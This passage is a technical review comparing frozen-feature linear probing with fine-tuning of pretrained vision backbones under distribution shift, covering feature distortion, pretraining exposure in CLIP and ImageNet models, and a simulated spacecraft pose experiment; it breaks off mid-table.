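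√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, w is the vector of true input weights, and θ is the angle between the space that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data. The quantity φ, defined by φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|, measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the best head v*. A badly chosen starting head makes φ large, which raises the minimum error.

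A second theorem shows that as ε shrinks to zero, the probe's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, except when the training data line up exactly with the features or at right angles to them. Fine-tuning does better on in-distribution data if the features have some error and the training data span more dimensions than there are features. In that case no linear head can fit the data perfectly on the frozen features, but fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

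With mediocre features, ε can be larger than the term before it, which makes the bound negative, so it rules nothing out. Kumar and colleagues tested this case with an older MoCo-v1 backbone, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. On Living-17, fine-tuning was more accurate than freezing both in-distribution (96% vs. 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% vs. 66%). Fine-tuning was also more accurate when the shift was tiny, as on CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% vs. 82.7%).

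Measurements of the features support the theory less firmly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the in-distribution ones. On the satellite images, the out-of-distribution features moved further than the in-distribution ones. In the linear model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data do not move at all. Real shifts are not at right angles to the training data, so the linear model may describe only part of what happens in a deep network.

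### Probing first and fine-tuning afterwards

If the trouble comes from a poor starting head, a better one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues fit a linear probe, use it as the starting head, and then fine-tune the whole model. In the two-dimensional example, the head then starts at 4/3 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. A partly trained head helps somewhat. If it starts at v = 1, the fine-tuned model predicts about 2.61 at (0, 3), between 1.92 and the correct 3.2.

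Probing first and then fine-tuning averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution on the real datasets, better than either probing or fine-tuning alone. It took about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning because the probing stage needs little. On Living-17, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Higher overall accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 models with the same in-distribution accuracy, 97.2%, the two-step model scored 90.2% on STL and the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 81.8%.

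In some of these results, training the backbone made it more robust than it was when frozen. On STL, the final two-step model scored 90.7%, while the frozen backbone scored 85.1%. With CLIP backbones on Living-17, however, the frozen system scored slightly higher than the two-step method. For the ViT-B/16, linear probing scored 87.6%, the two-step method 86.1% and ordinary fine-tuning 81.5%.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the explanation beyond linear networks, using an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights near the starting point. They found that the size of the head's weights matters as well as the head's accuracy. Early in fine-tuning, changes to the features grow in proportion to the head's weights, but the resulting changes to the output grow with the square of those weights.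 When the weights are large, a small change in the features is therefore enough to correct the output, and linear probing tends to produce large weights. Large weights can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate, but dividing all the scores by a suitable constant corrects this. Their experiments used language models, so they support the mechanism but don't test it on images.

### Calibration and other safety measures

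A user might want more than accuracy on shifted data. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared the same three methods on corrupted images, adversarial images, detection of images that belong to none of the classes, and calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy). They used CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17 with ResNet-50 backbones from MoCo-v2 and CLIP.

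No method ranked best on every measure. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning ranked best on average for accuracy on clean data and on corrupted or shifted data. Fine-tuning alone ranked best for adversarial accuracy and for calibration on shifted data, and linear probing alone ranked best for calibration on in-distribution data. On Living-17, for example, linear probing followed by fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (82.6%, against 71.7% for fine-tuning alone) but also the largest calibration error there (about 13%, against 7%).

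On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning did better than linear probing of the frozen model in almost every comparison. It scored 3.5 and 7.7 points higher on the two shifted test sets, and 5 to 10 points higher on corrupted images. It also separated foreign images from real test images perfectly, while the probe did only a little better than chance. One of the shifted sets was STL, on which Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite with the same type of backbone. Since the two groups used the same data and type of model, the result probably depends on the details of training.

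Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the two-step method stays so close to the probe that it inherits the probe's reliance on simple cues. They changed the probing stage to discourage this, for instance by perturbing its inputs, which helped somewhat.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the gap on ImageNet has since disappeared. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compares a new method with baselines including linear probing and full fine-tuning, using the CLIP ViT-B/16 backbone. In the table of out-of-distribution scores, the ImageNet column averages the same four test sets as in 2022. The iWildCam column gives macro-F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations. "No training" means that CLIP classifies by matching each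 image to the class names. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes the backbone but restricts each layer's change to a low-rank matrix, which needs far fewer trainable parameters.

| Method | DomainNet | ImageNet shifts | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.1 | 59.1 | 12.7 |
| Linear probing | 62.4 | 56.5 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 56.5 | 36.4 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 59.9 | 35.9 |

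In 2022, linear probing averaged 58.1% on the four ImageNet tests and fine-tuning averaged 48.1%. Probing's average has hardly changed since then, while fine-tuning has gained more than eight points with the same type of backbone, probably because of better training settings. The starting head may also have contributed, since CLIP can build a good one from the class names. Although the two methods now tie on average, probing still leads by five to six points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and trails on the other two tests.

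CLIP with no further training scores nearly eight points higher than the linear probe on DomainNet and 2.6 points higher on the ImageNet tests. Both systems use the same frozen backbone, so the difference must come from the head. Freezing preserves the features, but fitting a head to one kind of image can still make the system less robust than the original.

On iWildCam, full fine-tuning beats the probe by almost 12 points. CLIP's very low score without training suggests that its features suit these pictures poorly, which is when Kumar and colleagues expected fine-tuning to win. The two-step method does less well here than in 2022, scoring 60.0 on DomainNet and 31.8 on iWildCam, both below full fine-tuning. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) also found it ineffective for most vision transformers when training data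 are limited.

Fine-tuning also gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy than linear probing with backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled ImageNet collection. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trained a vision transformer pretrained this way on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Of seven methods, linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best reached at any point in training. With a similar backbone trained on DomainNet photographs, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found a smaller lead for fine-tuning, 55.1% to 49.0%. Kumar and colleagues had warned that ImageNet pretraining alone gives poor features for DomainNet.

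Feature distortion is easy to find in current models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and compared its features with the originals. Their similarity fell to 0.40 on a standard measure that equals 1 for features with the same geometry. They then added a penalty for changing the features, λ‖g_new(x) − g_old(x)‖², to the training loss. Similarity stayed at 1.00, and average accuracy on the four ImageNet shifts was 64.5%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 59.5% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

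This is good evidence that limiting distortion helps. However, Morelli and colleagues took the figure for ordinary fine-tuning from another group's paper, so some of the 5.4 points may come from other differences in training. It is also poor evidence for freezing, because the best system had a trained backbone. On iWildCam, where the original features were weak, the penalty slightly lowered the out-of-distribution score, from 35.6 to 34.7.

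*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) offers indirect evidence from the detection of manipulated photographs. At every DINOv3 backbone size, LoRA generalised to other datasets better than full fine-tuning did, and the gap was widest when training data were scarce. The paper attributes this to LoRA preserving general features. The result fits the distortion account, but it does not show how a fully frozen DINOv3 would compare.

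### Pathology and the quality of the features

Results are mixed in pathology, where laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a study by Enda and others of UNI, a backbone pretrained on tissue images. The frozen and fully fine-tuned versions did about equally well on local data, but the frozen one did better on patients from elsewhere. *Beyond Classification* (2026) reports that, for detecting dividing cells, a fully fine-tuned convolutional network was best on familiar data and a frozen pathology model was best on an outside dataset. The two systems had different backbones, so either pretraining or freezing could explain the reversal.

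However, *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) found that LoRA beat linear probing for nearly all the pathology backbones it tested, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) points to a possible reason. In one backbone, Phikon-v2, the original features grouped images by the hospital they came from rather than by whether the tissue contained cancer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the diagnoses at 0.00, so freezing the backbone would have preserved its sensitivity to the hospital. After fine-tuning, the groups matched the diagnoses at 0.67.

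Whether to freeze therefore depends on how well the pretrained features already suit the task. A team deploying a frozen backbone with a linear head can reasonably claim that its system is more robust than a fine-tuned one if the features work well on both familiar and shifted images, and if a carefully fine-tuned rival does worse on the shifted ones. Low zero-shot accuracy, or a linear probe that trails far behind fine-tuning on in-distribution data, suggests that the features may not be good enough. Both occurred on iWildCam, where CLIP scored 11.5 zero-shot in-distribution and the probe scored 31.6 against 46.5 for fine-tuning. The team's robustness claim would apply only to its own backbone, head and kind of shift, not to fine-tuning in general, since LoRA, a feature penalty or a better starting head can each remove much of the damage fine-tuning does.

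## The view that these experiments measure the pretraining data

Freezing works best when the pretrained features already suit the test images. The simplest way to get such features is to pretrain on similar images. The backbone has then been trained on images like those in the test, even though the head has not, so a high score may depend more on what the pretraining data covered than on any ability to handle unfamiliar images.

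Waterbirds is a clear example. Izmailov and colleagues applied Deep Feature Reweighting to pretrained backbones without fine-tuning them, so Waterbirds images influenced only the head. An ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy this way, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k), fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 94.0% to 94.3%.

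Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned to tell many of these birds apart during pretraining. The new head mostly had to sort them into two groups. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use Waterbirds as their main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

Results on other benchmarks depend more on training the backbone. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the retrained head's score for every backbone tested. The best CelebA result was 88.3% without fine-tuning and 92.2% with it. But Kirichenko and colleagues also got 88.3% with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the CelebA training set, so a stronger pretrained backbone made up for the lack of fine-tuning.

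### Duplicates, classes and styles

Pretraining exposure is the degree to which the pretraining data already contained the test images, their classes or their visual style.

Duplicate images are test images that also appear in the pretraining data, either exactly or as near copies. Classes are shared when the pretraining data contain other pictures of the same categories, often with labels or captions that name them. Visual style is shared when the pretraining data contain images made in the same way as the test images, even if they show other things. For example, a backbone trained on sketches of cats has had some exposure to the style of a sketch of a dog.

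A backbone can have one form of exposure without the others. ImageNet's training set shares all its classes with ImageNet-Sketch but includes few drawings and almost no copies of the test sketches. For ConvNeXt on Waterbirds, the exposure probably came mostly from shared classes, because Sagawa and colleagues made the composite pictures themselves, though the original bird photographs could still have been in the pretraining data. Removing duplicates from a pretraining set can therefore leave other forms of exposure in place.

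### Probing and fine-tuning at different distances from ImageNet

Researchers in domain generalisation train a classifier on several kinds of images, called domains, and test it on a kind they held out. They have usually started from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet with labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argued that this pretraining leaks information about the supposedly unseen domain.

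They compared linear probing with full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50. Two of their benchmarks vary the style of the images. PACS has 9,991 images of seven classes, shown as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, shown as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. For each test, they trained on three styles and measured accuracy on the fourth.

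They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how far most of these styles are from ImageNet. FID compares the average and spread of two image collections' features in a standard network, and a smaller value means the collections are more alike. The table lists the styles from closest to most distant.

| Held-out style | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
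| OfficeHome photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome artworks | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Probing is three or four points more accurate than fine-tuning on the three closest styles and 31 points less accurate on the most distant. On PACS photographs the two methods are nearly equal, at 97.7% and 97.4%. Overall, fine-tuning is far ahead on PACS (85.3% to 67.3%) and slightly behind on OfficeHome (65.5% to 67.9%).

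Yu and colleagues reason that fine-tuning makes more use of the task's training images, while probing relies more on the pretrained weights. If probing does better on the held-out style, they argue, then most of its accuracy there must come from pretraining. They tested this further by freezing the first one, two or three of the ResNet-50's four blocks of layers and fine-tuning the rest. Accuracy on four held-out domains rose as they froze more of the network.

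Those four domains were the photographs and artworks of OfficeHome, the photographs of DomainNet, and a set of photographs from the PASCAL collection. All four, including the artworks, are close to ImageNet by the distance measure, so the results can't show that freezing more layers helps in general. On PACS sketches, freezing the whole backbone was clearly harmful.

This makes it hard to draw general conclusions from frozen features. A researcher who tested only on OfficeHome would conclude that freezing makes a classifier more robust to a change of style, and one who tested only on PACS would conclude the opposite. The distance between the test images and ImageNet predicts which conclusion holds for a given style, but neither researcher would have varied that distance.

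The table doesn't show why probing wins on styles close to ImageNet. A backbone probably has better features for images that resemble its pretraining data, and Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion also predicts that probing wins when the features are good. The table also covers few styles. All four OfficeHome styles are closer to ImageNet than the three measured PACS styles, so any other difference between the benchmarks could account for part of the trend. For example, OfficeHome has 65 classes and PACS has seven.

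Yu and colleagues also suspected that exposure distorts comparisons between training methods. They reran ten methods with backbones pretrained without labels, and the ranking changed. RSC, which trains a network while suppressing the features it relies on most, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which is meant to make training behave similarly across domains, fell from third to eighth with a ResNet-50 and to sixth with a vision transformer. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of training, ranked first every time.

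These changes in ranking are weaker evidence than they look. With the vision transformer, the methods in second to ninth place all scored between 71.2% and 72.0%, so a gain of half a percentage point could move a method up several places. Yu and colleagues also changed how many domains they tested at once on two of the datasets, and took most of the old scores from earlier publications. Both differences may have affected the ranking, along with the new pretraining. SWAD's lead is better evidence that a method can help regardless of exposure, since it also came first when they trained networks from scratch.

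### How much duplicates explain

The case for exposure seems strongest for CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. OpenAI did not release those images, so researchers usually study versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched this collection for copies of test images. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, whereas ImageNet's own training set had near duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the closest match in its training data was poor, and up to 69% when LAION-400M contained a copy.

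Duplicates matter less than those figures suggest. Even if CLIP needed the copy to recognise every duplicated sketch, duplicates would account for at most 3.1 points of its accuracy. Sketches that appear often on the web may also be easier, for instance because they show the object clearly and in a common pose, so having a copy may not explain the whole gap between 35% and 69%.

A more demanding test is to remove every close match from the training data and train CLIP again. The researchers measured the similarity of two images by comparing their features in an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million images (LAION without its internal duplicates, plus the ImageNet training images). By this measure,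 the remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's training set is.

After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would have scored about 14% on the sketches. The retrained CLIP scored about 30 points higher than that, a difference called its effective robustness.

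This is good evidence against the simplest version of the leakage argument, that CLIP did well on sketches mainly because it had trained on copies of them or on very similar pictures. But the deletion targeted pictures that resembled a test sketch in both content and style. It removed a sketch of a dog if the test set had a similar one, but left many sketches of other animals and objects in the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not remove a whole style without a reliable way to recognise it.

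### CLIP trained on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), a second group with several of the same members, built the missing classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified textures. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category would belong there.

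Based on the classifiers' labels, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the set that the 2023 group had pruned of close matches, so the group's version of CLIP had trained on many drawings and paintings.

The researchers used the classifiers to assemble 57 million natural images and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on them from scratch. They trained other models on sets of the same size in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images, and one on 57 million random LAION images. All the models classified images by matching them to class names, with no further training.

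The test sets also needed cleaning, because in several of them, including ImageNet-R and DomainNet's paintings and clip art, at least 5% of the images belonged to the other category. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned versions of five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

| Training images (57 million in each set) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
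| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed, so the photographs-only model was not worse in general. Its training data presumably still had plenty of pictures of the same classes, since the filter selected by style and not by content. This result is therefore the best evidence here that shared style matters separately from duplicates and shared classes.

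The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because both sets contain only images that the strict classifiers accepted. The random set also has many ambiguous images, such as collages or photographs with large drawn elements, from which a model may learn something about drawings. For training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, the accuracy of the photographs-only models on most of the rendition tests stayed at about 40% of that of models trained on random LAION images.

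The photographs-only model still got 17.8% of the renditions right, far better than chance with this many classes, so accuracy on renditions did not depend entirely on having seen similar styles in training. The more natural images a training set had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photographs-only model also matched the robustness of CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION data when tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. Those tests are photographs, so the filter would not have removed similar pictures from the training data. The experiment therefore leaves open whether CLIP's robustness to unusual angles also depends on having seen similar pictures in training.

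The main limitation for frozen-feature research is that the experiments did not include fitting a head. Classifying by class name requires both good image features and a good match between those features and words. CLIP trained on photographs may produce useful features for drawings but fail to match them to the right words, and a linear head might then recover part of the lost accuracy. The models were also smaller and less accurate than the CLIP models that people use as backbones. The researchers expected the result to hold for larger training sets, which is plausible because it changed little across the training sets they tested, but the largest web collections are many times the size of the 57 million images they used.

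### Splitting the test by what the backbone already does well

Web-scale pretraining raises the scores of nearly every method, which can hide whether the methods themselves have improved. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2024) addresses this by dividing the test images according to how well the backbone handled them before any task training.

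Their backbone was a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. For each test image I with the correct label T, they computed

alignment(I, T) = g(I) · t(T) / (‖g(I)‖ ‖t(T)‖)

where g(I) is the image's feature vector and t(T) is the vector that CLIP's text encoder gives for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". A high value means that CLIP already placed the picture close to its label. Before splitting the data, they discarded images that scored below 0.15, because too many had the wrong label, and those above 0.4, because these often had the name of the object written in them. They then put the images below 0.21 in a poorly aligned part and the rest in a well aligned part.

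They did this for five domain-generalisation benchmarks: PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet, VLCS (photographs from four collections) and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four places). They trained every method on all the data from the training domains, without splitting it. The table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks. CLIPood and MIRO are fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to the original CLIP, and weight averaging combines the network's weights from different points in training.

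| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Weight averaging | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

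Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. On the well aligned images of PACS and OfficeHome, the best methods slightly beat a model trained on other images from the test domain. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining already provides, and learn few new features that carry over to other domains.

Their own figures suggest a milder conclusion. Some images are harder for any model, and the model in the last row also lost 15 points on the poorly aligned part. CLIPood's gap to that model is a fairer measure, and it is 6.3 points on well aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of both gaps comes from Terra Incognita, and on the other four benchmarks they average 0.4 and 7.6 points. CLIPood still falls further behind on poorly aligned images, but by much less than its drop from 84.7% to 57.1% suggests.

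Compared with CLIP without further training, CLIPood also gained more on poorly aligned images (9.0 points) than on well aligned ones (5.7). CLIP handled the poorly aligned images badly, so there was more room to improve on them, but if the method only exploited existing alignment, such a large gain there would be hard to explain. Ordinary fine-tuning fits the pessimistic view better, since it lost accuracy on both groups of images.

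Alignment is also an indirect measure of exposure. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why some images align better than others. In poorly aligned images, the object tended to be small or surrounded by other things, such as a car in front of a historic building. Such images can be hard for CLIP even if it trained on millions of similar ones. The measure is also partly circular, because CLIP classifies an image by choosing the label with the highest alignment, so it is likely to misclassify images that have low alignment to the correct label.

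A more direct measure of exposure, based on the most similar picture in LAION-400M, predicted accuracy after fine-tuning only weakly. Having similar pictures in the pretraining data seems to matter less than how well the backbone learned from them. Searching the pretraining data may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a backbone has an unfair advantage on a test.

### Preserved features or leakage

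When a frozen backbone with a linear head beats a fine-tuned one on shifted data, Kumar and colleagues take it as a sign that fine-tuning damaged good features that freezing preserved. Yu and colleagues see it instead as a sign that information about the test leaked into the pretraining. Their main evidence is that the advantage disappeared when they switched to backbones pretrained without labels. Their averages on OfficeHome follow.

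| Backbone | Pretraining on ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, no labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3, no labels | 61.0% | 68.0% |

They argue that pretraining without labels leaks less because it exposes the model to the images but not their categories. But Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of backbone, a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50, and found that probing beat fine-tuning on Living-17, Entity-30 and STL. So the lack of labels can't by itself explain why probing lost on OfficeHome.

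The coverage of the pretraining data could explain the difference. Living-17 and Entity-30 consist of ImageNet pictures, so a backbone pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet had trained on photographs of both the training and test subtypes. OfficeHome includes clip art and artworks, which ImageNet mostly lacks. This pattern fits Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that one way to get good features is to pretrain on data that cover both the training and test distributions, even without labels.

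They also considered coverage when choosing their backbones. They picked CLIP for DomainNet because it had been trained on many photographs and sketch-like images, and said that fine-tuning might do better on the satellite task if the backbone were pretrained on ImageNet instead of satellite images. Most of their ten tests therefore come from cases where they had reason to expect good coverage, so the tests are not a neutral sample of how backbones perform on new kinds of images.

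The DomainNet results are consistent with an effect of exposure to each style during pretraining. After training on sketches, probing led fine-tuning by 32 points on photographs, 24 on paintings and 16 on clip art. Photographs are probably the most common of the three in CLIP's training data, as they are in LAION, but they may also be the easiest to classify.

Coverage does not reconcile all the results. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the labelled and unlabelled backbones were trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so they covered the same styles equally well. Probing still came out ahead with the labelled backbone and behind with the unlabelled one, so something about the labels must matter. ImageNet's categories may overlap with OfficeHome's, in which case the labels could have exposed the backbone to some of the same classes. Or training with labels may arrange the features so that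 a linear head can separate objects more easily, including objects that were not among the labels.

The second explanation has some support. With the ResNet-50, removing the labels from pretraining lowered the probing score by 24.5 points but the fine-tuning score by only 8.2. Most of the reversal therefore came from the probe getting much worse, which would happen if the features were less suited to a linear head. Even on OfficeHome's photographs, the style closest to ImageNet, the MoCo-v2 probe scored 56.7%, compared with 79.7% for the probe on features pretrained with labels.

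Some of the probes of models pretrained without labels may also have failed for reasons unrelated to exposure. With SimCLR-v2, which also needs no labels, probing scored 7.5% and fine-tuning 53.8%. Random guessing among 65 classes would score about 1.5%. The low probing score seems more likely to reflect an undertrained head or badly scaled features than what the features contain. Kumar and colleagues also fitted their probes differently, so the two groups' probing results may not be directly comparable.

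The two readings can both be true of the same backbone, because preservation describes what happens to good features during fine-tuning, while leakage explains where those features came from. The remaining disagreement is over whether the result is evidence about styles or classes that the pretraining data did not cover, and here the evidence favours Yu and colleagues. The frozen backbone lost by a wide margin on styles that ImageNet covered badly, such as PACS cartoons and sketches.

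### An experiment that could decide

The clearest test would vary only exposure. The CLIP models from the 2024 experiment, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues released, are well suited to this. One was trained only on natural images, and another on the same number of images, 13 million of them renditions. The two models have nearly the same accuracy on photographs.

A researcher would take both backbones, fit a linear head to each on ImageNet photographs, and separately fine-tune each on the same photographs. All four systems would then classify the cleaned rendition tests. If P is the accuracy of probing and F that of fine-tuning, the quantity of interest is

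D = (P_exposed − F_exposed) − (P_unexposed − F_unexposed)

If probing led by ten points with the exposed backbone and by nine with the unexposed one, D would be only one point, and style leakage could not be the main reason for probing's advantage. The frozen features would have helped with a style that was absent from pretraining except for the few renditions the classifier missed.

Suppose instead that probing led by ten points with the exposed backbone and trailed by two with the unexposed one. D would be twelve points, and probing's advantage would depend on exposure. Researchers could then no longer treat that advantage on renditions as evidence that frozen features carry over to new styles. The result would not refute the theory of feature distortion, which assumes good features.

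Testing whether shared classes explain probing's lead on OfficeHome requires a separate experiment. A researcher could pretrain one backbone on labelled ImageNet and another on a version in which the categories that resemble OfficeHome's are replaced with an equal number of images from other categories. If probing still led with the second backbone, shared classes would not explain its lead. Yu and colleagues compared labelled with unlabelled pretraining, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of shared classes because it changes the whole training method along with the class information.

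### Why exposure matters less for a deployed system

Someone who needs a working classifier can reasonably argue that exposure is an advantage, since pretraining on a wide range of images is meant to make fewer things unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues accept this and say that anyone who wants high test accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available. They recommend less exposed backbones only for measuring how well a method generalises from its training data.

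A botanical garden might have thousands of labelled plant photographs and want to sort a collection of old drawings. Suppose it fits a linear head to CLIP features of the photographs, using a new loss, and the resulting classifier correctly identifies 85% of a random sample of the drawings. The garden can rely on that figure for the rest of the collection, whether or not CLIP's pretraining data included botanical drawings, or even some of these.

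The inventor of the loss cannot use the 85% in the same way, because it does not show that the loss helps a classifier generalise from photographs to drawings. The backbone may have learned about drawings in pretraining. Comparing the loss with an ordinary one on the same features is more informative, since both heads benefit from the same pretraining. Even then, the size of the improvement may depend on the backbone. A head on ConvNeXt features that already gets 94% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group leaves little for a better loss to correct. The same loss might help a lot, or do harm, with features that separate the birds less well.

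The reply on behalf of deployed systems also holds only if the benchmark and the deployment had similar exposure in pretraining. Public benchmarks often consist of pictures from the web, like CLIP's training data. Pictures from a factory camera, a microscope or a wildlife camera may have few counterparts in that data. On Terra Incognita, CLIP without further training scored 33.2% and CLIPood 58.5%, while a model that had also trained on pictures from the test locations reached 92.4%. A team that had looked only at PACS, where CLIPood scored 96.8%, would have had no warning of this gap.

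## Whether a result on frozen features holds once the backbone is trained

Comparing two methods on the same frozen features is fair to both, but many readers of the comparison will train the backbone, and they need to know whether the same method will still be better.

The direct test is a two-by-two experiment. A researcher measures how much a method improves on its baseline with the backbone frozen, then measures it again with the backbone trained. The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

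interaction = (gain with a trained backbone) − (gain with a frozen backbone)

If the benefit with a trained backbone is about the same as with frozen features, the frozen result carries over. If it is smaller, the frozen experiment overstated the benefit. Two studies from November 2026 made this comparison and found different results.

### Spacecraft images from a simulator

Dolgov used 28,000 simulated images to train the system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, because labelled photographs of a particular spacecraft in orbit hardly exist. The test images are real photographs of a satellite mock-up under two kinds of light. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs have soft, diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth. The 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs have a harsh directional beam, which causes hard shadows, glare and saturated pixels. Dolgov used no real images to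 train or choose the model.

The system was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a small two-layer head. Dolgov either froze the whole backbone or trained its last stage together with the head. In each case, Dolgov either left the training images unaltered or applied random photometric augmentation. This changed brightness and contrast, added blur, noise and a soft bright blob to imitate glare, and erased small patches. Dolgov ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds. The table gives the average rotation error in radians. Random guessing gives an error of 2.207 (about 126 degrees).

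| Backbone | Augmentation | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 1.044 | 1.763 | 2.004 |
| Frozen | Yes | 1.185 | 1.708 | 1.876 |
| Last stage trained | No | 0.317 | 1.166 | 1.534 |
| Last stage trained | Yes | 0.322 | 0.987 | 1.468 |

Augmentation reduced the error more on sunlamp (by 0.128) than on lightbox (by 0.055) when the backbone was frozen, but more on lightbox (by 0.179, against 0.066 on sunlamp) when the last stage was trained. From the frozen results alone, one would have concluded that this augmentation mainly protects against harsh light.

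The individual seeds support only part of this reversal. The next table gives the reduction in error from augmentation for each seed. (For the frozen columns, Dolgov compared against heads retrained on cached features for all three seeds, whose average sunlamp error was 1.986 instead of 2.004.)

| Seed | Lightbox, frozen | Lightbox, trained | Sunlamp, frozen | Sunlamp, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
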